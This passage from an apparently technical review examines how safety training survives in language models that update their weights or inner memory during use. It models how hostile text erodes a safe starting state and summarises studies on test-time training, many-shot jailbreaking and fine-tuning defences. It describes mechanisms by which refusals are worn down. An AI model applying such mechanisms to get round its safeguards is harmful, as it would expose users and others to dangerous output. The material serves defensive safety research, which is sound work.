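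End-to-end training comes closest to the simple view because it has no key or value projections for post-training to change. The slow weights still have some influence on the update, because the gradient for an updated layer depends on its input from the layers below and on how the layers above use its output. Tandon and colleagues also update only the last quarter of the model's blocks, and give each of these a second layer that stays fixed during use, to preserve knowledge gained in pretraining. Fine-tuning could presumably store some of a model's safety behaviour in those fixed layers too.

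In-Place TTT has a learned target but no learned gate. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Select-TTT* that this hurts accuracy. On a test of questions about long chat histories, adding In-Place TTT to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised accuracy only from 33.4% to 33.6%. When they used the test's annotations to identify the passages containing the answers and wrote those more strongly, accuracy rose to 37.8%. When they instead wrote irrelevant passages more strongly, it fell from 34.8% to 29.6%. How strongly the memory writes each passage therefore affects accuracy, but post-training has no gate here to control it. Post-training could still change the size of the keys and targets, which is a clumsier way to control how strongly passages are written.

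Post-training can shape an update rule only if the model already has one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through post-training when Wu and colleagues added In-Place TTT to it, so that training shaped W_0 and the surrounding layers but could not have shaped the update rule. The same applies to any finished chat model that is given an inner memory, unless developers repeat the safety training afterwards.

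Hope is the strangest case, because most of φ changes during use. It replaces the key and value projections of Titans with small memories, and does the same for the functions that set the step size and the forgetting. Each memory m also generates its own target. First, the value memory computes v_t from the current token. Then m passes v_t through itself,

v̂_t = m_(t−1)(v_t)

and takes a step towards returning v̂_t for the key k_t. The query projection is the only projection that stays fixed. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies a simplified form of this design to images, describes the stored content and the learning dynamics as evolving together, as one coupled system.

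Fine-tuning a Hope model could therefore set the update rule it has on the first token, but not directly the rule it has after a long document. A training signal from late in the document has to pass back through every earlier write to correct these memories' starting states, and forgetting weakens that path most. Hope also has slower-updating layers behind these memories. A developer can load their starting weights from an existing transformer and keep them close to those weights by using a step size near zero. Post-training changes to these layers would then last longer, but the layers would learn less during use.

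Nobody appears to have tried any of this on a safety-trained model. According to smallhours19's *HOPE*, the page for an unofficial reproduction with 30.6 million parameters, the original has no official code or weights.

### What later training has moved so far

No published study appears to measure φ before and after safety training in gated delta-rule models or any other model with an inner memory. This is surprising for gated delta-rule models, since developers have released the weights of several large ones. The existing evidence comes from other kinds of training or from ordinary transformers.

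Later training can build an update rule. Feng and colleagues added In-Place TTT to Qwen3-4B-Base, an ordinary pretrained transformer, with the convolution set to zero so the updates did nothing at first. They then trained the model on about 35 billion more tokens, in sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. On RULER, a test of long-context tasks, it scored 78.7% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 74.3% for a copy that had the same training without the updates. At 128,000 tokens, the scores were 77.0% and 74.8%. In a separate set of smaller models, removing the learned convolution hurt performance most on long inputs, while removing the projection hurt it most on short ones.

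So training after pretraining turned an update that did nothing into a useful one. Kim and Kothari's gains in recall also suggest this, though their scores don't show whether the model got better at writing to its memory or at reading from it. Both teams used long texts and rewarded the model for using what it had read. Safety post-training usually does neither, so these results are better evidence of what post-training can do with φ than of what a typical safety run will do.

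In ordinary transformers, post-training changes nearly everything slightly. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* measures the change in each block relative to the size of its original weights. The average is 0.6% for a version of Mistral that had mostly supervised fine-tuning, 4.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 11% to 16% for the Llama-3.2 models. The paper links the larger changes to heavier use of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That is plausible, but model size may also matter. The Llama-3.2 models are small, and among the Qwen models in the same comparison, those with under a billion parameters changed three to four times as much as those with three billion or more.

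The parts of a transformer most similar to φ are the key and value projections of its attention layers. Whether post-training changes attention more or less than the rest of the network seems to depend on the measure. In three Llama models, *Weight Patching* (2026) finds larger average changes in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process each token separately, than in attention. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examines a model its developer specialised for medicine. The MLPs account for 87.8% of the total squared change in the projections, almost exactly their share of the parameters (87.4%). Relative to their original size, some attention projections changed the most.

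If the developers of Qwen and Kimi train all their models' weights, as the Qwen2.5 comparison suggests Alibaba did for that model, then post-training very probably changes φ slightly. The effect of that change is much harder to determine. It could be large, because a change of a few per cent is enough to turn a base model into a chat model, and a gate that forgets slightly faster on every token could have a large effect over a long document. But most post-training data has nothing to do with safety, and training may have changed φ to improve coding or the format of answers. Comparing a base model with its released chat version could not show whether safety training or other training caused the change.

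*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) studies refusal directly, measuring how strongly the MLPs in a transformer push its internal representation towards refusing. Six pairs of base and post-trained models received the same plain-text prompts, and in every pair the push was stronger in the post-trained model. The distribution of this push across layers varied more with how the prompt led into the response than with post-training.

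In models such as Titans, Qwen and Kimi, MLPs of this kind are slow weights outside the update rule. If post-training works there as it does in transformers, much of the refusal could come from layers that act on what the memory returns, while the memory still stores harmful content much as before. In end-to-end training and In-Place TTT, the inner loop updates some of these MLPs as the model reads. Some of the effect of safety training would then be in W_0, the starting values of weights that begin to change with the first update.

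## How long a safe starting state lasts

If post-training makes W_0 safe but doesn't change the update rule, the model starts each conversation in the state its developer intended. The updates begin to change that state as soon as the user's text arrives, and how long it lasts depends on the update rule.

### A memory of one number

Let the memory again be a single number, M. When M is positive the model refuses a harmful request, and when M is negative it complies. Each update moves M a fraction β of the way towards a value v that the model computes from the text:

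M_n = M_(n−1) + β(v − M_(n−1))

This is the gated delta-rule update for a key of one, with no forgetting and a constant step size (β here, η in the earlier formulas). Suppose the context pushes towards complying, so that v is −1 every time. After n updates,

M_n = −1 + (M_0 + 1)(1 − β)ⁿ

With M_0 = 1 and β = 0.1, the memory falls to 0.8 after the first update and 0.62 after the second. It is still positive after six updates, at 0.06, and turns negative on the seventh.

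| Starting state M_0 | Step size β | Update at which M turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 35 |
| 1 | 0 for such content | Never |

Training W_0 alone can move a model from the first row of the table to the second. Tripling the starting value only doubles the time before the sign flips, because that time grows with the logarithm of M_0 + 1. The time is almost inversely proportional to the step size β, so reducing β helps much more. With β = 0.01 and a start of 1, the sign flips at update 69. With β = 0.1, the memory would have to start at about 1,300 to last that long.

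M ends up near v wherever it starts, as long as the gate β is above zero. A developer who wants the refusal to last indefinitely therefore has to change v or β for this kind of text, and both depend on φ. If the value projection turned the same hostile passage into v = 0.2, M would fall from 1 towards 0.2 and never turn negative. Setting β to zero would keep M at 1, but this would have to happen only for hostile text, because a model with β at zero for all text would have no working memory.

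M recovers just as fast. After a long hostile passage it is close to −1, and seven updates towards v = 1 make it positive again. So with β = 0.1, M depends far more on the last few dozen updates than on how safe it was at the start. Clearing the memory between conversations also restores M to 1. If a service saved the memory instead, four hostile updates one day and three the next would have the same effect as seven in a row, provided nothing else changed M in between.

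A real memory is usually at least a matrix, which gives the starting state some protection that a single number lacks. Suppose W_0 stores the value M_0 under the key that a harmful request produces, and a hostile text keeps writing −1 under another key. Both keys have length one, and c is the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. After many updates without forgetting, the memory's output for the harmful request approaches

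(1 − c²)M_0 − c

This is negative only if c is above about 0.62 when M_0 = 1, or above about 0.85 when M_0 = 3. A text about something quite different would not flip the refusal, however long it was. Text with many different keys still could, because together those keys may cover the direction of the refusal's key. Even this protection depends on φ, because the key projection determines how similar the keys are.

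Some memories do not overwrite what they already hold. In-Place TTT adds its updates together, which for a single number gives M_n = M_(n−1) + βv. If M starts at 1, with β = 0.1 and v = −1, it reaches zero at the tenth update and turns negative at the eleventh. The starting value never fades, because it stays in the sum. But M has no lower limit, so a long hostile text could push it well below −1, into a state that takes just as long to undo.

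### Forgetting without any push

A forgetting gate shrinks the starting state even when the text is harmless. If the memory loses 1% per token, about 5% of W_0 remains after 300 tokens (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Forgetting alone moves M toward zero but cannot make it negative. Near zero, the memory has little effect on whether the model refuses, which then depends mostly on the slow weights. But forgetting also makes it much easier for hostile updates to turn M negative. Suppose a user's first 300 tokens write nothing relevant, so that M falls from 1 to 0.05. One hostile update with β = 0.1 is now enough to make M negative, where at the start it took seven. After the same 300 tokens, a memory that started at 3 would turn negative on the second such update instead of the fourteenth.

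Forgetting in Gated DeltaNet applies to the whole state, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out, so dissimilar keys don't protect a safe starting state from it. KDA could in principle keep some channels longer than others.

The 1% rate is within the range researchers have measured. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports how many tokens each of the 15 heads in a small model's memory takes to forget all but 1/e (about 37%) of its content. Six heads took one to three tokens, and the other nine took 5 to 322. At a loss of 1% per token, it would take about 100. Even the slowest head, if it forgot at a constant rate, would keep only about 0.01% of its starting state after 3,000 tokens.

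Some models forget more slowly. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) studied Mamba-2, a related architecture whose memory decays but does not correct errors. In one layer, three of the first eight heads still held more than 99% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. The paper treats this as a fault, because the model had not learned to forget and its memory became unstable on texts longer than those it was trained on. A safe starting state would last in such a head, along with almost everything added to it later.

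How long a head remembers may be settled largely before training begins. In Gated DeltaNet, the share of a head's starting state that survives s tokens of forgetting is

exp( −a Σ_(t=1…s) softplus(z_t + b) )

where a and b are learned numbers that stay fixed in use, z_t depends on the current token, and softplus is a smooth function that turns any number into a positive one. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DAMI*, trained models of about 100 million parameters on five billion tokens and compared these numbers before and after. The correlation between initial and trained values was 0.93 for the logarithm of a and 0.94 for b, although the initial values were random. When they instead spread the heads' memory spans evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 4,096 tokens before training, and also set how strongly each layer's gates respond to the text, Gated DeltaNet's average score for finding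 planted facts rose from 30.4% to 44.4%.

A high correlation does not rule out a uniform shift, since every head's memory could now decay a little faster without changing the order of the heads. Still, if pretraining mostly preserves the initial differences between heads, safety training probably does too, because it is much shorter and rarely rewards retaining information over thousands of tokens.

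Developers also can't simply remove the gate to protect W_0. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced the gate because the earlier DeltaNet was notably limited without one. Clearing out old content helps reduce interference in long or cluttered texts.

### Safety in the slow weights

A slow weight has the same value on the hundred-thousandth token as on the first. In the one-number example, suppose the model refuses when M_n + s is positive, where s is a constant that training has stored in the layers after the memory. With s = 0.5, a memory that starts at 1 holds out until update 14, the same as tripling its starting value. With s above 1, the model refuses however long the hostile text is, because M never falls below −1. (In a memory that only adds, M has no such floor, so M would eventually outweigh any constant.)

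In *State-offset Tuning*, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) tested much the same contrast on Mamba models, though not for safety. They compared training a starting state with training a fixed offset that the model adds at every token. The starting state's effect is multiplied by a coefficient that tends to shrink as the model reads, but the offset's effect is not. On a test of turning questions into database queries, a Mamba model scored 57.4% with the offset and 51.8% with the trained starting state. The gap was about one point on a summarisation test and on a collection of language-understanding tasks.

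A starting state can still have a large effect after most of it seems to have gone. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers, whose starting states are zero by default. In *S0 Tuning*, Young (2026) trained only these states, using about 48 correct solutions to programming problems. On 84 other problems, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 48.8% to 72.2%.

Young then compared the model's predictions from the trained start with those from the usual zero start at each position in the prompt. The start's direct influence fell roughly exponentially, reaching 0.03% by the last token of the prompt. But in 23 of 27 problems the model had previously failed but now solved, the new answer differed from the old one at the first character. Young's explanation is that a slight bias remained in the memory, just large enough to change the first choice, and that everything the model wrote afterwards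 built on that choice.

This is plausible if the leading candidates for the first character were nearly tied. When a model is deciding whether to refuse, a small influence may change its opening words just as easily. If so, a safe W_0 could matter for longer than its surviving share suggests. But the same sensitivity would also help a hostile text, whose own writes are more recent. The problems were also short, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect remains after a long document. A version with a fixed offset did somewhat better here too, gaining 27.1 points against 23.5 for the trained start.

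The models people use may have no safe starting state to lose. Most of those with a matrix memory start it at zero, so whatever they learned about refusing must be in their slow weights. This is consistent with *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which finds a shared internal representation of refusal in transformers, state-space models, recurrent models and hybrids.

The nearest equivalent of W_0 in such a model is the state of the memory after the model has read the developer's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, give a reason to think that the fading of those instructions from the memory may be harmful, even though they stay available through the ordinary attention layers. They had Qwen3.5-4B read an instruction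 to answer only in a given language, then erased either the inner memory or the attention layers' stored keys and values before asking a question in another language.

With both attention and the inner memory intact, the model used the requested language 97% of the time. That fell to 70% with only the inner memory and to 1% with only attention, though the model with only attention could still name the requested language when asked. When the model had to look up a value in a short list, its accuracy was 98% with only attention and 0% with only the inner memory. The researchers found the same division in Falcon-H1-3B, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers.

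Erasing half of a model's state creates a condition that never occurred in training, which could explain some of the collapse. A second experiment avoided this by combining the attention store from one text with the inner memory from another. In at least 99% of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first text and its language came from the second.

Afendulev and colleagues did not test refusal. If refusal behaves like language, a model could reach a point in a long conversation where it can still quote its safety instructions but no longer follows them. This is only a possibility, because their contexts were short and they removed the memory outright instead of letting it fade. Public models would be enough to test it.

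### When the rule is plain gradient descent

The clearest behavioural evidence comes from ordinary transformers whose weights experimenters updated during use. They used standard gradient descent and chose the loss and step size themselves. Post-training had not shaped this update rule or trained the models to withstand it. It could have affected the updates only by setting the starting weights, which in turn influenced the gradients.

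*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, May 2026) tested seven safety-trained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest setting, the model took a few gradient steps to get better at predicting the words of the user's prompt, then answered it. The prompts were 50 plainly worded harmful requests with no example answers. The model answered each one ten times, and the experimenters then restored its weights. They used low-rank adaptation for the main comparison.

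Before any update, the models gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 4% of the prompts on average. After updating, the average was 17%. The second average uses the worst number of steps for each model, so it is higher than the average at any fixed number of steps. The table shows the averages over the seven models at each fixed number of steps, and the results of repeating the experiment on 100 prompts from another benchmark.

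| Gradient steps | 50 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% |
| 1 | 13% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 7% | 10% |
| 10 | 6% | 9% |
| Worst number for each model | 17% | 23% |

The models behind these averages differ widely. Qwen2.5 7B went from 2% to 38% after one step, and Llama3 8B from 2% to 22% after two. Gemma 7B never rose above its initial 10%. The two largest models changed little. Llama3 70B went from 4% to at most 8%, and Qwen3 32B never exceeded its initial 2%. With 50 prompts, each prompt counts for two percentage points, so the change in Llama3 70B amounts to two prompts.

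These results don't establish that large models are safe from this. The experimenters adapted the settings for the two largest models from those of smaller ones instead of tuning them separately. On a third set of 48 requests, about especially dangerous subjects, Qwen3 32B's rate of harmful answers rose from 10% to 25%, while Llama3 70B's stayed at 2%. The experimenters also tested Qwen3 8B and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS through a commercial fine-tuning service, and got no harmful answers after five or ten steps. For Qwen3 8B, this is weak evidence of safety, because on the experimenters' own machines its rate had been 16% after one step but only 2% after five or ten.

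The damage was usually greatest after one or two steps and then shrank, unlike in the one-number memory, where each update takes M further in the same direction. The way the experimenters scored outputs may partly explain this. After several steps on a single prompt, a model can start to repeat itself, echo the request or produce gibberish, and an automated judge tends to mistake such output for compliance. When the experimenters added 50 broken outputs to a set of 300 answers that people had labelled, the judge called all 50 unsafe, and its accuracy dropped from 91% to 78%. They therefore used a second judge to detect broken outputs and counted these as safe. This correction is sensible, but a lower figure after ten steps may now reflect broken outputs as well as refusals.

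One possible explanation for the rise is that the updates make a model more compliant with all requests. After two steps, six of the seven models refused fewer harmless requests than before. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, which had the largest rise in harmful answers. After the single step that caused that rise, it refused 6.8% of harmless requests, up from 2.4%. So the update seems to have made at least that model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

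When an attacker controlled what the models adapted to, all seven gave harmful answers to most of the prompts. Antonelli and colleagues also propose a detector that a provider could run on each update.

The experiment's simplest setting uses the same loss as end-to-end test-time training, next-token prediction on the text the model has just read, so it is the closest available evidence on how a safety-trained end-to-end model might behave. An end-to-end model has the advantage that its outer loop prepares W_0 for updates, but this preparation would not extend to refusals if the safety examples were too short to trigger an update.

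### Whether updates amplify what is already there

If a model updates on its own answers, its starting state might have a lasting influence, because that state determines the first answers, which determine the next update. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) argues that safe models do become safer as they learn this way, and that unsafe models become more harmful.

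Khattar and colleagues studied a method in which the model answers each prompt 64 times and the most common final answer counts as correct. Reinforcement learning rewards each answer that matches, which makes such answers more likely. The changes accumulate over 250 steps with no reset. They applied the method to five chat models, the largest with eight billion parameters, on a mixture of maths problems and prompts from one of three collections of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals). They then measured the share of harmful answers to similar prompts they had held back.

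Across the 15 combinations of model and collection, the share of harmful answers fell in 13, stayed at 1% in one and rose in one. Twelve started with mostly safe answers, and their results fit amplification well. The other three started with mostly harmful answers, which amplification would have made more harmful. Only one became more harmful, going from 82% to 94%. Another hardly changed, from 90% to 88%, and the third fell from 74% to zero.

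Khattar and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the voting method, which counts the last token of each answer as its vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, so their votes match, while harmful answers end in many different ways and split the vote. The rule therefore favours refusal even in a model that mostly complies. In terms of the one-number memory, v was positive, and a negative start did not prevent M from rising.

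Training with the jailbreak prompts made the models safer, but every model did worse at maths than after the same kind of training without them. In the worst cases, the models fell back on stock phrases for the maths as well. After training with one of the prompt collections, Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.2% in maths, compared with 10.8% without it, and often called a problem "classic" and gave the answer as 0. This reliance on stock phrases probably also explains some of the fall in harmful answers.

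With maths problems alone, the share of harmful answers changed by six percentage points or less in 14 of the 15 combinations, and in the other it fell from 35% to 5%. When Khattar and colleagues mixed the maths with 50 ordinary instructions instead of the jailbreaks, harmful answers to one jailbreak collection became more common in all five models. Llama-3.2-3B went from 4% to 20% and Llama-3.2-1B from 9% to 22%, while Llama-3-8B went only from 1% to 3%. This result counts most against amplification, which would have made the models safer, because all five started out giving mostly safe answers to that collection. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the reward for following ordinary instructions also made the models more willing to follow harmful ones.

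## Alignment training and the speed of learning from context

If safety training changes only where a model starts, a safety-trained model should start further from harmful behaviour but learn it from its input as fast as a model without that training. Nobody seems to have tested this on a model with an inner memory. The closest measurements come from ordinary transformers, whose weights stay fixed during use but which still adapt to examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. For instance, a transformer given ten English words with their French translations will usually translate an eleventh.

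Transformers can pick up unwanted behaviour from examples in the prompt. When a prompt contains enough examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, a model that would normally refuse the final request becomes more likely to answer it. Researchers can draw a learning curve by plotting this likelihood against the number of examples. Comparing the curves from before and after alignment training shows whether the training changed where the curve starts or how steep it is.

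### Intercept and slope

In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured such curves using the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful response. The NLL is high when the response is unlikely and falls towards zero as it becomes certain. It also registers changes while harmful answers are still too rare to turn up in a sample. On every task they tried, the average NLL followed a power law:

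NLL(n) = C n^(−γ) + D

If the floor D is zero, the curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. C sets the height of the line, which Anil and colleagues call the intercept, and the exponent γ sets its slope. They treat the intercept as a measure of how the model behaves without any examples. (Strictly, the formula has no finite value at n = 0, and C is the NLL after one example.)

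Suppose harmful answers become common once the NLL falls to some level N. If D is zero, reaching N takes (C/N)^(1/γ) examples. When C is ten times N and γ is 0.5, that is 100 examples. Doubling C raises the number to 400, while halving γ raises it to 10,000. A developer worried about very long inputs would therefore much rather reduce the exponent γ than raise C.

Standard alignment training did not slow learning from context. Anil and colleagues tracked the curves through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, mostly with Anthropic's Claude 2.0. The intercept rose, so harmful responses became less likely when there were few examples, but the exponent did not fall. Reinforcement learning can also make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, which alone might have raised the intercept, but further experiments ruled this out as the main cause.

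The researchers then targeted the problem directly by fine-tuning a model to respond harmlessly to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. As before, the intercept rose and the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts had the same result in a smaller model. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, describes this kind of fine-tuning as merely delaying the harmful answers.

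One curve did flatten when the prompt contained harmless examples. The fine-tuned model's probability of a harmless response stopped rising as the number of examples grew, because the model already gave such responses without them. A flat curve can therefore mean that the model has nothing left to learn from the examples. For harmful responses, a flat curve is reassuring only if the NLL is also high.

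Anil and colleagues also found power laws on ordinary tasks such as answering trivia questions, and these were steeper in larger models. They warn that if a model uses the same circuits to learn harmful behaviour and ordinary tasks from context, it may be hard to stop the harmful learning without damaging its ability to learn anything else this way.

### Prior odds and evidence

A power law describes these curves but doesn't explain them. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a different formula by assuming that the model behaves like a Bayesian learner, which starts with some degree of belief in each of several hypotheses and revises it based on how well each one predicts the data. Here the hypotheses are tasks, such as "the assistant answers harmful requests" and "the assistant refuses them".

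With two tasks, let ρ⁺ be the prior probability of the answering task and ρ⁻ that of the refusing task. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the two tasks give to a response like those in the examples. The efficiency K is how many full updates each example is worth, since a long, informative example should count for more than a short one. After n examples the odds in favour of the answering task are

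odds(n) = (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) · (P⁺/P⁻)^(Kn)

The model's probability of a harmful response is then an average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by its belief in each task. The prior sets the starting point, and the likelihood ratio P⁺/P⁻ and the efficiency K together set the speed of learning.

Suppose each example doubles the odds of the answering task. If the prior odds are 1:10, four examples raise them above even, because 2⁴ is 16. If safety training cuts the prior odds a thousandfold, to 1:10,000, it takes 14 examples, ten more than before, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384.

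| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Efficiency K | Examples needed to pass even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 34 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 2 | 0.1 | 133 |
| Either | 1 | Any | Never |

As with the one-number memory, a safer start helps only logarithmically, and slower learning helps in proportion.

The two laws give different predictions for how much a safer starting point helps in a long context. Under the Bayesian law, a lower prior adds a fixed number to the examples needed, while under the power law, a higher intercept multiplies the number needed, so the benefit grows with the length of the context. The data don't show which law is right. When Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families, the average errors ranged from 16.0% to 16.8% of the mean probability. They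 say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

### Light and heavy fine-tuning in small models

Arora and colleagues wanted to see which terms of their law change during post-training, so they first used models small enough to train from scratch. The training data came from five hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that emit symbols depending on a hidden state. Each process served as one task. The language models used the GPT-2 architecture, with up to 16 layers and 114 million parameters.

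All five processes were equally common in the training data, so the researchers knew what the prior should be. The fitted priors were roughly equal, and K rose when each example was longer. Given only the first 5% of a learning curve, the Bayesian law predicted the rest best, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the power law. Given the first 10%, the power law was slightly more accurate on average, so these results support the Bayesian reading only modestly.

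They then fine-tuned the models on a single process, using 1% to 100% as much data as pretraining would use in five passes. A small amount shifted the prior strongly towards that process but left the model's knowledge of the other four largely intact, and examples in the prompt could still bring those processes back. Larger amounts also damaged that knowledge, lowering the probabilities that the model gave to the right symbols within the other four processes, and examples could recover less. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to shift the prior.

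Direct preference optimisation affected task knowledge more broadly, lowering the probabilities within all five processes, including the one it was meant to favour. This is a known side effect of a loss that rewards only the gap between the preferred and the rejected response.

So enough post-training changes more than the prior, even in this simple setting. But the evidence on heavy training is harder to interpret, because the formulas fit it worse. For supervised fine-tuning, the Bayesian law's error grew from about 3% with the lightest training to about 11% with the heaviest. The fitted parameters are therefore least reliable where they suggest the largest change in what the model can learn.

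### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues also compared two public versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Base, which was only pretrained, and Instruct, which Meta also post-trained. They tested both on harmful requests, three questionnaires about unpleasant personality traits, and two sets of ordinary reasoning questions. For the harmful requests, they measured the probability of a fixed, compliant opening phrase, which is easier than judging whole answers but less direct.

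The Instruct model gave the unsafe behaviours a lower prior probability, but with enough examples in context, the probability it assigned to the unsafe task still rose to near certainty. Arora and colleagues take this as further evidence that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

The paper's own fits are less clear-cut. The table gives the efficiency K and the probability P⁺ for the unsafe tests. The questionnaires have two values of P⁺ because the fit covers both examples that display the trait and examples that display its opposite.

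| Test | K, Base | K, Instruct | P⁺, Base | P⁺, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62, 0.61 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.98 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61, 0.63 | 1.00, 0.99 |

K more than doubled for harmful requests and fell by more than half for the personality traits. The speed of learning also depends on the ratio of P⁺ to P⁻, so a lower K doesn't necessarily mean that Instruct picks up bad personality traits more slowly. The second pair of values for machiavellianism shows why, assuming that P⁻ is 1 − P⁺, which seems reasonable for yes-or-no questions. In Base, the ratio is 0.61 to 0.39, and with K at 0.160 each example raises the odds by about 7%. In Instruct, the ratio is 0.992 to 0.008, and each example raises the odds by about 38% even with the lower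 K. On these assumptions, Instruct would learn the trait several times faster than Base.

Some of these differences may be artefacts, because different combinations of K, P⁺ and P⁻ can produce almost the same curve. The fit for harmful requests is also much worse than the others, with an error of 19% for Instruct against about 2% for the personality tests. The experiment is good evidence that instruction tuning failed to stop this model from learning unsafe behaviour in context, but much weaker evidence that the speed of learning stayed the same. It also cannot separate the effects of safety training from those of the rest of Meta's post-training.

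The prior and the speed of learning are also hard to separate in theory. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor, how quickly examples identify the right task depends on the pretraining distribution, which also supplies the prior. According to *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), the balance between prior belief and new data emerges from training on many tasks, and developers cannot directly control it.

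Training might still adjust that balance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model trained on many regression problems can learn how far to trust its examples as well as how to fit them. In the simplest case, the model estimates one number from n noisy observations. If the noise has variance σ² and the true numbers vary around zero with variance τ², the best estimate is the average observation multiplied by

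n / (n + σ²/τ²)

When the two variances are equal, nine observations move the estimate 90% of the way from zero to their average. When the noise variance is nine times larger, they move it only halfway. A model trained on noisier problems should therefore learn to change its estimate more slowly. A developer would want a model to be similarly slow to learn from examples of harmful behaviour, but not from other examples.

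### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, seem to have achieved something like this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned all its layers on about 4,000 examples, in one pass. Some examples were long prompts in which an assistant repeatedly gives harmful answers or insults the user, followed by an appropriate final response. Others were ordinary conversations, and a few were number sequences to continue, which they included to preserve in-context learning. For the long prompts, they computed the loss only on the final response.

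They then fitted a straight line to the NLL of harmful responses as the number of examples grew. Judging by their projections, the slope is the change in NLL each time the number of examples doubles. A negative slope means adding examples makes the harmful response more likely. The last two columns below give the share of answers that two automated judges rated appropriate after the longest prompts, which had 48 examples (28 for the third set).

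| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Appropriate before | Appropriate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | −0.056 | −0.029 | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.032 | +0.036 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.036 | +0.006 | 78–79% | 96% |
| Insults | −0.057 | +0.003 | 3–4% | 97–100% |

The slope halved on one set and vanished or reversed on the others, two of which came from sources not used in fine-tuning. On those two, the intercept fell slightly, from 1.48 to 1.43 and from 1.54 to 1.43, so the whole improvement came from the slope, the reverse of what Anil and colleagues found.

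On the set where some slope remained, the intercept rose from 1.07 to 1.25. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that inappropriate answers begin at an NLL of about 1.0, and project that the fine-tuned model would reach that level after roughly 256 (2⁸) examples. Their fitted line gives about 390. If the training had raised the intercept but left the slope at −0.056, the line would reach 1.0 after about 22 examples, so most of the projected delay comes from the change in slope.

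Nobody has checked that projection. The experiments stopped at 48 examples, about as many as would reliably fit in the 8,192 tokens that Ackerman and Panickssery allowed, and 256 examples would take about 32,000 tokens. (Llama 3.1 accepts up to 128,000 tokens, so a direct test is possible.)

They attribute the difference from the earlier result to their training data. Half of their adversarial prompts marked the speakers with improvised labels instead of the model's standard ones, and they say that without this variety the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts may also matter. Theirs contained eight to 49 harmful examples, or up to 65 insults, so no test prompt was longer than those in training. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with at most ten examples and tested on prompts with 30. Fine-tuning may flatten the curve only over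 the lengths it covers, but this would not explain why the single power law that Anil and colleagues fitted kept the same slope even below ten examples.

The fine-tuning appears to have left ordinary in-context learning intact, at least on the one task that tested it. Given up to 64 examples and no instructions, the model labeled strings of ones and zeros as odd or even practically as well as before. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within what chance could produce, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But in ordinary conversations, the automated judges preferred the original model's answers 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20% of the time, apparently because of style.

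This is some evidence against the worry that harmful and harmless learning must slow down together. But labelling digits is a very simple task, and the training mixture had included other number patterns. The result leaves open whether the model still learned equally well from a long technical document, or from examples of a harmless but unusual persona.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried a version in which the loss covered some of the harmful responses inside the prompt. They hoped this would help the model distinguish its own words from words a user had attributed to it. This version flattened the slopes remarkably well, but they judged it too dangerous to pursue because it might teach the model the behaviour they wanted to prevent. The flat slopes could also mean that the model had less left to learn from the examples, as with the harmless responses that Anil and colleagues measured.

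### Evidence from 2026

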